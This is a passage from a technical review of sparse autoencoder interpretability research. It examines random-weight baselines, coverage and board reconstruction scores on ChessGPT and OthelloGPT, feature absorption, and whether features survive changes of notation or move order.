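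The directions are now the columns of $WD$, but the sparse strengths $z$ are unchanged. A second network with another random matrix would have different directions but the same $z$. Ideal SAEs on the two networks could therefore find features whose activations correlate perfectly, even though neither network has learned anything.

Features from two networks may match only because they were already present in the input. This differs from agreement that arises because both networks learned the same thing from the same data. If both learn that a full stop follows "pone", they share something real about how they work. Training SAEs on two untrained networks with different random weights, and correlating the features, would measure how much agreement the input alone can produce.

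Lan and colleagues ran a related control, comparing SAEs on Pythia 70M with SAEs on a copy whose weights were random except for the token embeddings. The geometric similarity was very low, and only 1% of feature pairs passed the filters. They take this as evidence that their method detects what trained networks compute. But they trained these SAEs on only 100 million tokens, and in their other comparisons using SAEs trained that briefly, only 2% to 4% of pairs passed. The 1% is therefore much less striking than it would be against the usual 20%.

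### Random networks can have features that are easy to explain

Heap and colleagues applied the usual tests of SAE quality to SAEs from untrained networks. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They scored explanations of 100 features per SAE much as Paulo and Belrose did, except that the language model judged marked tokens instead of whole passages.

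On Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks largely overlapped. A control that replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time scored close to chance. Reconstruction was also similar in many settings. Lan and colleagues' SAEs had an average explained variance of 0.75 on the trained Pythia 70M and 0.71 on the random copy.

Heap and colleagues found that features in the trained and random networks differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, while in the random ones features tended to fire on one or a few tokens in every layer. A feature that fires only on the word "span" is easy to explain and gets a high score, but it reveals very little about what a network has learned.

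Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer. Many of the resulting SAE's features fired on a single token, while others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as code. The team couldn't find sensible explanations for the second group, and concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the text alone would. Explanation scores distinguished trained from random networks well in that small model, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models than in their largest.

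According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the findings as valid but questioned how much they show about SAEs, since they were partly due to how the explanations were produced and scored. Heap and colleagues themselves claim only that average explanation scores fail to show SAEs finding anything extra in trained networks, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

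Some tests do separate the two kinds of network. As *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found, few features from a random GPT-2 reappear when the SAE is retrained. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in small groups of a network's raw dimensions, without an SAE. Its unsupervised search found no coherent features in Qwen 3.5 4B, Gemma 3 4B or Mistral 7B when their weights were random. (One of the 200 candidates for Mistral passed the automatic test, but it combined unrelated tokens such as "widely" and "itched".)

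This suggests reporting single-token features separately when comparing networks. A match between two features for "span" is weak evidence of shared learning. Matching features for a phrase such as "more or less" provide better evidence because the network has to combine several tokens to recognise it.

### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. They used three baselines:

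- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors keep their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder vector can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors stay random, so training can change only when a feature's response counts as firing and what the feature adds.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features on layer 12 of Gemma. The classification test uses the single best feature for each concept, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test swaps some feature strengths, for example between "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while its other predictions about Paris stay the same.

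| SAE | Explained variance | Classification | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Explanation scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Across all the settings Korznikov and colleagues tested, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing, so their claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. But the margins were often small, which undermines the idea that a good score proves an SAE has found the network's own features.

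The baselines are also only partly random. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each feature should fire. Explanation and classification scores depend on this, so it isn't surprising that they hold up. Freezing the encoder is the harsher test, and only about 30% of the features in that baseline had explanation scores above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder's vectors are also fairly free to move during training. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random vector has almost no chance of starting within 0.8 of any particular feature's direction, such as a chess network's direction for "knight on f3". But a vector that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that start, which is far above chance in 2,304 dimensions. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers that 0.6 to 0.31, yet the editing score falls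 only from 0.728 to 0.681, so this freedom explains only part of the result.

These baselines should fail a test of agreement between seeds. If two soft-frozen SAEs start from different random vectors and both tilt as far as they can towards the same direction, the resulting vectors would have a similarity of only about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. Yet in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 68% of the features in one set of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B passed that threshold in at least 95% of runs. Those features must have moved a long way from their random starts towards something the activations have in common.

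Features may be meaningful as groups even if they aren't individually. Korznikov and colleagues test this with a classifier that uses the best five features instead of one. The trained SAEs beat the best baseline by only 3.0% to 7.9%. This is some evidence against meaningful groups, but five features chosen for one concept are a small sample of the structure that a whole dictionary could share.

Another objection is that the tests are too imprecise. Chanin concludes that two of the SAEBench tests should not be used to evaluate SAEs, and that the others are noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed. This may partly explain why trained and random SAEs get similar scores. Korznikov and colleagues would probably agree, since they present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a verdict on SAEs.

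Their experiments on artificial data also help explain why features may fail to match. They built activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features and three other types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all from the most common ones. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. If real SAEs behave like this, two networks could share many rare features that neither network's SAE finds.

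### What a chess or Othello version would add

These comparisons between networks all use language models. ChessGPT is small enough to train several times from different seeds, with several SAEs trained on each copy. Researchers could then compare SAEs on the same copy with SAEs on different copies, as Wang and colleagues did, and also check every feature against the true board.

Linear probes on every copy would show whether a missing feature was absent from the network or just missed by the SAE. Copies trained on random legal moves instead of human games could show which features depend on how humans play.

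The experiment would also need copies of the network with random weights. Two untrained networks could both yield a feature for the characters "Nf3", and these features would correlate well even though neither network tracks the board. Heap and colleagues note that SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones, unlike in their own results on text. They suggest that words for concepts are often rare in language, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in games. If so, the text of the moves would explain less of the agreement between chess networks than ordinary text does between language models.

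## Does a feature fire on all the game states that share a property?

When the property is a single fact, such as "there is a knight on f3", a typical SAE feature in a network trained on chess or Othello moves fires on only some of the positions that share it. Several features together can cover most of those positions.

### Why the same test found 9 properties and then 33

In early 2024, Robert Huben tested whether an SAE would learn the contents of an Othello board without labels. He trained his own OthelloGPT, then a linear probe for each square. A square can be mine, yours or empty, so the 64 squares give 192 pairs of a square and its contents. The probes detected 180 of these pairs well. The other 12 belong to the four central squares, which hold discs when the game starts.

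Huben called a detector good if its AUROC was above 0.9, meaning that it ranks a random position with the property above a random one without it more than 90% of the time. In his 1,024-feature SAE, only 9 of the 180 pairs had a good feature. All nine features detected whether a square was empty, which is easy because a square stays empty until a move there appears in the game record. Corner discs can't flip, but on the other squares, where discs can, the best feature for ownership reached an AUROC of only 0.83.

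He later found 33 good features instead of 9, using a different SAE but the same network and the same standard for a good feature. His first SAE was trained on layer 6 and used the same vector for a feature's encoder and decoder. After readers suggested changes, he tried earlier layers and let the two vectors differ. Most of the gain seems to come from the choice of layer, because SAEs on layer 3 had up to 30 good features and separating the vectors added only a few. The network may use information about single squares less by layer 6, because it is close to outputting legal moves.

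Huben's network was also weak. About 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01% for Li and colleagues' network. But this probably doesn't explain the low count, because another team trained SAEs on layer 6 of Li and colleagues' network and got very similar results.

He also retrained the first SAE ten times, changing its starting weights and the order of the training data. Good features kept appearing for the same parts of the board, mainly the squares around the centre and the corners. This is some evidence, from a board game, that SAEs from different runs detect and miss the same properties, though it doesn't show that their features have matching vectors.

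Several readers objected that the network may not represent the board one square at a time. One of Huben's features supports this. It fired when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white, and partially when E2 to E6 were. Even if the network does represent single squares, an SAE may learn combinations, because one feature for a line of five discs gives a sparser code than five separate features. In that case, combining several features should recover a fact that no single feature detects.

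### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues measured both possibilities, using SAEs on layer 6 of ChessGPT and OthelloGPT. They started with board state properties, one for each kind of piece on each square, leaving out empty squares. This gives 768 properties in chess (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece) and 128 in Othello (64 squares, each with the player's disc or the opponent's).

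The next step turns each feature into a yes-or-no detector. If $f_i^{\max}$ is the highest strength that feature $i$ reaches on a large set of positions, the detector is

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ f_i(x) > t \cdot f_i^{\max}, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

With $t = 0$, any activity counts as firing. The best threshold was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

**Coverage** finds the single best feature for each property and averages the F1 scores over the set of properties $\mathcal{G}$:

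$$\text{Coverage} = \max_t \ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_i F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

(This version uses one threshold for the whole SAE, as the paper's text describes. Its printed formula would allow a different threshold for every property.)

**Board reconstruction** tests features together, so no single feature has to fire on every state with a property. Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to find every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 for a property. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that the property was true whenever at least one of those features fired. Together, these predictions give a predicted board for each position. If the true board has 20 pieces to find, and the features predict 18, 17 of them correctly, the F1 for that board is $2 \times 17 / (18 + 20) = 0.89$. The final score is the average F1 over all test positions.

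Testing on separate games is important because the search covers 6.3 million pairs, given 8,192 SAE features and 768 properties. If a feature fires only three times in the first 1,000 games, there could easily be a knight on f3 each time by chance. Testing the feature on the second set of games would reveal the coincidence.

These are the best scores from more than 500 SAEs for each game:

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
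| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAEs on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SAEs on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The probes recover nearly the whole board from the activations. Groups of SAE features recover most of it, especially in Othello, but the best single feature for a property is typically a mediocre indicator of it.

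The same paper's breakdown by property gives lower best scores for chess pieces, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, and the reason for the difference is not obvious. Reconstruction is much higher than coverage in both sets of scores.

### How a reliable feature can miss most cases

Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 400 of 1,000 positions. One feature fires on 100 positions, and 98 of them have the knight:

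$$\text{precision} = \frac{98}{100} = 0.98, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{98}{400} = 0.245, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.98 \times 0.245}{0.98 + 0.245} \approx 0.39$$

When the feature fires, there is almost certainly a knight on f3, but it fires on only a quarter of the positions with a knight there.

Now suppose the SAE has four such features, and no two of them fire on the same position. Together they fire on 400 positions, and the property holds in 392 of them. A rule that combines all four features therefore has precision, recall and F1 of 0.98. Coverage would give this SAE 0.39 for the property because it counts only the best feature.

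Karvonen and colleagues explain their own gap in the same way, saying that many of their features detect configurations of pieces. When such a feature is active, that is strong evidence for every piece in its configuration. In one of the chess SAEs, for example, a white knight was on f3 in 98% of the cases where a certain feature was active at all. When the feature was above half its maximum strength, a black bishop was also on g4 in 98% of cases.

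Combining features doesn't always work this well, because their mistakes add up too. For example, ten features might each fire on 100 positions and be right on 95. If their correct firings overlap and cover only 300 of the 400 knights, while their 50 mistakes all fall on different positions, the combined precision is 300/350, or 0.86. This is below the 0.95 threshold that each feature met on its own.

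The two scores also weight the board differently. Coverage counts a black queen on a1 as much as a white pawn on e4, however rarely the queen is there. Reconstruction scores only the pieces on the board, so common placements matter more. If SAEs learn common placements better, this difference in weighting widens the gap.

### What the scores leave out

Reconstruction in chess drops from 0.85 to 0.01 when the network has random weights. This separates trained networks from random ones far more clearly than explanation scores did for large language models, partly because Karvonen and colleagues ignored pieces still on their starting squares. They did so because anybody can guess much of an early position from how long the game has lasted. When they included those pieces, the score for an SAE on ChessGPT's first layer, where probes find very little of the board, rose from 0.01 to 0.52.

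They also scored chess positions only when White was about to move, because features tend to represent the board relative to the player whose turn it is. One feature responded to a knight on e2 when Black was to move, and to a knight on e7 when White was to move. They interpret it as detecting an opposing knight on the e-file, one square from the opponent's back rank. If it were tested on every position against the label "knight on e2", it would seem to be wrong half the time. Testing only on White's turn avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how well the features work when Black is to move.

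Karvonen and colleagues also tested properties that matter for legal moves and strategy. The table below gives F1 scores for some of them. The last two columns give the score of the best single feature in any SAE on each network.

| Property, for the player to move | Linear probe | Best feature, trained network | Best feature, random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
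| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| May still castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Can give check next move | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Has a fork on major pieces | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Has a pinned piece | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

En passant is a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after an opposing pawn advances two squares. It is rare, and the text never announces that it is available, so a feature with an F1 of 0.90 is an impressive result for a method without labels. The queen feature looks even better at 0.96, but a random network does almost as well. Players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on, so the move number alone is a good clue. (Check gets a perfect 1.00, although the game text marks it with a plus sign.)

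The score of 0.54 for "can give check" is also less than it seems. Suppose a property is true in a share $p$ of positions. A feature that is always on has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

For $p = 0.35$, this is 0.52. A useless feature could therefore reach the random network's score just because the property is common, so a coverage score is hard to interpret without such a baseline. The combined rule, which requires high precision, scored 0.27 for this property on the trained network and 0.03 on the random one.

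The probe also does poorly on forks and pins. ChessGPT may not represent these properties linearly, or at all, so not everything the SAE misses is necessarily a failure of the SAE. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, makes the same point about low coverage in general.

### Feature absorption

A feature can fail to fire because of the absorption described earlier, where a more specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. Training favours absorption because it lowers the L1 penalty. Suppose a network represents "knight on f3" and "pawn on e4" as perpendicular directions of length one. When both pieces are present, two separate features each fire at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activation vector at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. So if the SAE has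 a feature for the pair, its loss is lower when the general knight feature does not fire on these positions.

The resulting knight feature would mean "knight on f3, except when there is a pawn on e4". The exception would be easy to miss if you looked only at positions where the feature fires, because they all have a knight on f3.

The clearest evidence comes from a language model. *A is for Absorption* examined a Gemma Scope SAE with a feature that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. Its F1 was 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". A separate feature for "short" fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

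The researchers tested whether this small component mattered by ablating the "short" feature and measuring how strongly the model still favoured S as the word's first letter. Ablating this feature had a much larger effect than ablating any other. The effect disappeared when they removed the S direction from the feature before ablating it, so the model was getting the first letter from the "short" feature.

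In the same paper's toy model, the gap depended on one concept implying the other. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly.

Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Sparser SAEs also tended to have first-letter features with high precision and low recall, while SAEs with many active features had the reverse. No SAE matched the linear probe. The measured absorption rates are probably too low, because the test counts a case only if the general feature does not fire at all and one other feature clearly replaces it. *SAEBench* reports that absorption is often partial, with the general feature still firing weakly. Raising the firing threshold would then lower that feature's measured recall.

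In a board game, absorption would lower coverage much more than it would lower reconstruction. The feature for the knight-and-pawn pair has perfect precision for "knight on f3", so the combined rule would include it and cover the states that the general feature misses. Karvonen and colleagues' results match this pattern, but their low coverage could also be because the SAE never learned a general knight feature.

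### Do better SAEs close the gap?

If absorption were the main cause of low coverage, an SAE with less absorption should do better. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduces an SAE designed to reduce absorption. It trains nested groups of features, much like the ordered SAEs described earlier, and the first group must reconstruct the activation on its own. If a general feature in the first group didn't fire on difficult cases that a specific feature in a later group covers, that first reconstruction would be worse.

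On the language model Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs with 40 active features had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. On ChessGPT, however, Bussmann and colleagues found no significant difference in coverage or reconstruction between Matryoshka SAEs and the ReLU, p-annealing (the declining-exponent penalty described earlier), Gated and TopK types. All of them did best with about 150 active features or fewer, and their best scores were similar. With more active features, the Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than the others.

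This counts against absorption as the main reason for low coverage in chess, but not decisively, because the comparison didn't measure absorption on ChessGPT. The nested design also favours features that reduce error on many inputs, and a feature for a common opening formation might do that better than one for a single knight. So a Matryoshka SAE could avoid absorption and still have no general feature for a knight on f3.

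Other results suggest that the type of SAE can matter a great deal. Karvonen and colleagues found higher coverage with p-annealing than with a constant L1 penalty. Their SAEs with 8,192 features also scored better than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on standard measures of reconstruction and sparsity. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) compared eight types of SAE on OthelloGPT, each with about 219 active features. Their board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938.

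Bussmann and colleagues compared SAE types over a range of sparsity levels, so each could reach its best result. The Othello comparison instead fixed the sparsity at the average of the eight types' best levels, which may have suited some types and hurt others. The range of results is still wide enough that a researcher who picks an SAE type and a sparsity level without checking can end up with features that miss most of the board.

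### Starting from the feature

All these tests start with a list of properties and look for features that match them, so a feature that fires on every position with a particular pattern would score poorly if that pattern wasn't on the list. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a UCLA master's thesis, started from the features instead and searched for a rule that predicts when each one fires.

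Zhang trained a six-layer transformer on random games of Othello on a 6×6 board. When a position had n legal moves, an average of 99.62% of the model's top n predictions were legal. For each position, a program computed about 700 yes-or-no facts, including the contents of each square, which discs had just flipped and which moves had been played. Zhang then fitted a decision tree to each SAE feature to predict from these facts whether the feature fires. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Has anybody played on square 16?", that leads to a prediction.

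| Layer | Features tested | Rule with F1 above 0.99 | Rule with F1 above 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 617 | 35.8% | 50% |
| 1 | 714 | 28.2% | 61% |
| 2 | 663 | 20.7% | 64% |
| 3 | 351 | 15.4% | 64% |
| 4 | 460 | 10.2% | 59% |
| 5 | 4,108 | 6.8% | 43% |

Some features fire on almost every position that shares a property. One feature in layer 2 was active until a player moved to square 16, and its one-question rule had an F1 of 1.000. But many of the cleanest rules concern the list of moves rather than the board. Near-perfect rules become rarer with depth, while the share of features with a fairly good rule hardly falls until the last layer. The rules in later layers tend to be long, and a tree that needs ten questions in a row may predict a feature well without making it very clear what the feature detects.

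These F1 scores may be too high. Zhang sampled equal numbers of positions where a feature fired and where it didn't. On a balanced sample, a rule that catches 99% of a feature's firings and wrongly predicts firing on 1% of other positions has a precision of 0.99. If the feature fires on only 1% of all positions, the same rule produces as many false alarms as hits, and its precision drops to 0.50. If the samples used for scoring were also balanced, the F1 scores would overstate how well the rules explain rare features.

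Zhang also tried random forests of 100 trees each. For 20% of SAE features, neither a single tree nor a forest got above 0.90, and Zhang concludes that these features need facts missing from the list of 700. The exact share is uncertain because 70% of SAE features had a good single tree in this second analysis, while the counts in the table add up to only about 50%.

Poor training could be the reason for the unexplained features, although Zhang rules it out because the network still predicts legal moves almost perfectly when the SAE's output replaces its activations. Zhang trained the SAEs end to end, on the network's predictions, and Braun and colleagues found that end-to-end SAEs from different seeds can preserve predictions equally well with quite different features. Another seed might yield more features with simple rules, or fewer.

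The thesis also gives some causal evidence that one fact is spread over several features. In one game, Zhang switched off ten features in layer 4 whose rules involved an opposing disc on square 20. The network's total probability for moves that would be legal only without that disc rose from 20.0% to 34.1%. Switching off an unrelated feature left it at 20.4%. The ten features together clearly influence how the network treats the square, although a shift of only 14 points suggests that much of the information survived elsewhere. All experiments of this kind used a single game.

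### Who decides which positions are similar?

Every score in this section depends on which properties the researchers chose. Karvonen and colleagues chose their strategic properties using their own knowledge of chess and earlier research on AlphaZero, and they list this as a limitation. *Playing Dumb* (2026) applies their approach to Maia-2, a chess network that imitates players of different strengths, but uses its own list of 93 concepts and scores features by AUROC instead of F1. A feature could score well on one list and badly on the other while firing on the same game states.

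The choice of description can even change whether a feature scores well or badly. A feature for the knight and pawn together can have perfect recall for that pair but low recall for "knight on f3". Neither result shows which description is closer to how the network divides up positions.

Every feature perfectly detects at least one property, namely being "a position on which this feature fires". A claim that a feature generalises is therefore informative only if the property can be defined without referring to the feature and was fixed before the test. Somebody who wants to use a feature as a knight detector has to measure how well it detects knights, even if another description fits the feature better. If the aim is to learn what the feature represents, the search for a description can be freer, as long as the description is then tested on positions from new games, sampled so that the feature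 fires as often as it normally does.

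## Does a feature still fire when the same position is written or reached differently?

In the one direct test on a chess network, two researchers deleted a redundant character from ChessGPT's input, which left the position unchanged. Thirty features that had seemed to detect check then almost never fired. For positions reached by different move orders, the evidence comes from networks' predicted moves, not from SAE features.

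### Thirty features for check

*Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* (Kutasov and Steinberg, 2024) examines one of the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on layer 6 of ChessGPT. By the earlier study's measures, 30 of that SAE's 4,096 features perfectly classified whether the player to move was in check. Those measures covered only the full stop after a move number (as in "26."), where White is about to move.

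"Perfectly" seems to refer to precision. One of the study's authors wrote in a comment that many of the features fire only on checks but that many checks don't activate them, so their recall is low.

The features were also more specific than "check". One responded to attacks by a knight, another to a rook or queen attacking from the side, and a third to a bishop or queen attacking from the top left. Two others responded to a rook or queen attacking from above, and their activity was highly correlated. Nearly all of these descriptions had exceptions.

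Whether a feature fired also depended on the place in the notation. Kutasov and Steinberg sorted the characters of 100 games into seven categories, such as full stops, piece letters and the "x" that marks a capture. Almost half of the SAE's features had their strong activations concentrated in one category. They therefore suspect that many of the 30 check features don't affect the predicted move at the full stop, although the 30 together do.

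To show this, they set all 30 features to 0.3 of their maximum strength and let the network continue. They corrected for the SAE's reconstruction error so that the edit would change little else. When White was not in check, the edit raised the score for "K", the letter that begins a king move, from about zero to by far the highest of any character. It also raised the scores of characters that can't follow a full stop, so it did more than simulate a check. They report no control experiment that raises 30 unrelated features by the same amount.

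### Deleting a plus sign

Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, as in "Nd4+". The sign is redundant, because the moves already determine whether the king is under attack. When Kutasov and Steinberg cut games off just before a plus sign, ChessGPT predicted the sign about 97% of the time.

They then deleted the "+", changing "Nd4+ 26." to "Nd4 26." The 30 features almost never fired at the same full stop as before. The network's chance of predicting a legal move fell from about 100% to about 60%.

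The features seem to respond to the plus sign that marks check, but some must combine it with information about the board, because the sign doesn't show whether a rook attacks from the side or from above. The way the features were found makes it more likely that they rely on the sign. In ordinary games the plus sign and check always go together, so a feature that responds to the sign can be a perfect classifier. A feature that relied on the network's own calculation of check would probably make occasional mistakes, as the network does when it predicts the sign, so a search for perfect classifiers might miss it.

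A second possibility is that the network also represents the check in another form. Kutasov and Steinberg point out that a network that ignored the check and picked at random among otherwise legal moves should do much worse than 60%. But they didn't measure that baseline, and ChessGPT doesn't pick at random. Some natural moves, such as recapturing the piece that has just moved, happen to get out of check. The network could also compute a legal reply in its last two layers, after the point where the SAE reads its activations.

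The SAE might also represent this other form with different features. About 3,900 of its features were active in ordinary games, and the test covered 30. If none of the others responds to an unmarked check either, the information could be in the part of the activation vector that the SAE doesn't reconstruct.

In ChessGPT's training data, a missing plus sign is excellent evidence that there is no check. Deleting the sign from a checking move therefore gives the network conflicting evidence about whether the king is attacked. The features may become less active partly because the network itself no longer represents the king as attacked, which would also explain the illegal moves. But the features lost nearly all of their activity, while the network still produced a legal move more than half the time, so this probably explains only part of the drop.

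Kutasov and Steinberg describe the project as five days of hacking and warn that it may contain bugs they haven't caught. Nobody seems to have published a replication.

It would also be useful to make the opposite edit and add a plus sign to a move that doesn't give check. If the features fired, they would be responding to the symbol rather than the position. Another option is to train the network on a notation without check marks. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) did this in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, with 16 million Lichess games that Karvonen had also used. Their notation gives only the starting and destination squares, as in "e2e4". An SAE trained on such a network could find check only if the network had computed it from the moves.

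### Different move orders, same board

Transpositions, where different move orders lead to the same game state, are a fairer test than deleted symbols because both move sequences are normal games. In chess, castling rights and en passant options must also match, since they can differ even when the pieces are on the same squares.

There seems to be no published test of this kind for SAE features. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked the same question about the network's predictions. If two move sequences $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to the same Othello board, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The test samples 30 continuations from the network after $s_1$, each running to the end of the game, and checks that every move $a_j$ in them satisfies

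$$m(a_j \mid s_1 a_1 \dots a_{j-1}) > \epsilon \ \Rightarrow\ m(a_j \mid s_2 a_1 \dots a_{j-1}) > \epsilon$$

where $m$ is the probability that the network gives to a move and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. A single violation means that the pair fails. Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the network separates boards that really are different, and whether it keeps playing legally when random legal moves replace some of its own. They used two networks from Li and colleagues, one trained on random games and one on championship games.

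| | Championship games | Random games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same board: pairs that pass | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Different boards: precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Different boards: recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Fully legal games, no moves replaced | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fully legal games, 1% of moves replaced | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Fully legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The score of 0.00 is less damning than it looks, since the test is so strict. If two sequences meet after six moves, the 30 continuations contain about 1,600 moves. A network that broke the rule on one move in 300 would pass less than 1% of the time, assuming independent errors. (By the same arithmetic, a score of 0.98 allows only about one violation in 80,000 moves, which is remarkable.)

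The threshold is also harder for the championship network to meet. In random games every legal move is equally likely, so each one's probability is usually far above 1%. In championship games a legal but bad move may be close to the threshold, and a change from 1.1% to 0.9% counts as a failure. Move order can also help predict human play, because it may reflect a player's habits or strength. Even a perfect predictor of championship games might therefore give different probabilities when the same board is reached by different routes.

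None of this explains the results with replaced moves. At a replacement rate of 1%, 34% of the games contained an illegal move. About 45% of 60-move games contain at least one replaced move at that rate, so roughly three in four of those games had an illegal move. *From States to Dynamics* takes this as a sign that the championship network probably memorised statistics of familiar sequences.

It isn't clear whether the cause is human play or a shortage of data. Yuan and Søgaard count 132,588 games in the championship dataset and 23.8 million in the synthetic one, about 180 times as many. Vafa and colleagues' experiments with taxi routes in Manhattan suggest that the amount of data isn't the only factor. A network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes scored 0.10 on the same-state test, while one trained on 31 million slightly varied but still efficient routes scored 0.05. A network trained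 on 91 million random walks scored 0.50, although the random walks were again the largest dataset.

The OthelloGPT trained on random games treats different routes to a board almost identically, so if one of its features fired after only one of two routes, the SAE would be the most likely cause. In the network trained on championship games, the same behaviour could accurately reflect a network that treats the two routes differently. ChessGPT is somewhere in between, since it was trained on human games, but on 16 million of them.

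### One game in two vocabularies

A network can represent the same board in two different sets of directions, which a single feature can't cover. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks with OthelloGPT's architecture on mixtures of two games. One mixture paired ordinary Othello with Iago, the same game with its vocabulary scrambled so that the token for one square stood for another. They then trained separate linear probes for the two versions and compared the probe directions for the same fact, such as "my disc on c3".

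The two sets of directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.03, no better than chance. After the best rotation of one set onto the other, the similarity rose to 0.98. Random directions also reach 0.68 after such a rotation, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has a lot of freedom to fit 192 vectors. Chawla and colleagues got better evidence by fitting a single rotation to the activations and testing it on new games. When they gave the network an ordinary Othello game and rotated its activations partway through, it predicted the matching Iago moves almost perfectly. This worked at every layer except the last.

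Chawla and colleagues conclude that the board representation is largely independent of notation. That is true of the arrangement as a whole, but an SAE feature has a fixed direction. Write $h$ for the activation on an ordinary game, $\Omega$ for the rotation and $e$ for a feature's encoder vector. The same game in Iago notation gives roughly $\Omega h$, so the feature's response changes from $e \cdot h$ to $e \cdot \Omega h$, and nothing keeps the two similar. A second feature with encoder vector $\Omega e$ would respond correctly, since

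$$(\Omega e) \cdot (\Omega h) = e \cdot h$$

An SAE trained on both notations could therefore need two features for every fact about the board. An SAE trained on one notation would probably miss the other's features, even though the network plays well in both. Chawla and colleagues used only probes, so these remain predictions. A missing plus sign is a different case, because ChessGPT never learned a notation in which checks go unmarked.

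The probe directions are much closer when the two games share a vocabulary but differ in their rules. In a variant where a move flips only the outermost two of the trapped discs, the directions had a similarity of about 0.95 to those for ordinary Othello in the early and later layers. In a second variant, where a move removes trapped discs from the board, the similarity was about 0.67. Steering one game with the other's probes worked nearly as well as using its own, even in the second variant. A feature for a disc on c3 could plausibly carry over from one of these games to another, but it would fail on a game with identical rules and different tokens.

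### Mirrored boards and swapped colours

A mirrored position is equivalent to the original, but it isn't the same game state. A "knight on f3" feature shouldn't fire after a left-right reflection, which moves the knight to c3. At most, we can expect a partner feature, "knight on c3", to fire just as reliably. Only features for properties that the reflection preserves, such as "White is in check", should fire on both boards.

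Chess has few exact symmetries to test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tests how consistently language models evaluate chess positions. It rotates boards by 180 degrees after removing the pawns, since pawns move in only one direction. Even then, 223 of its 500 original positions had castling rights that the rotated versions lacked, so those pairs weren't strictly equivalent.

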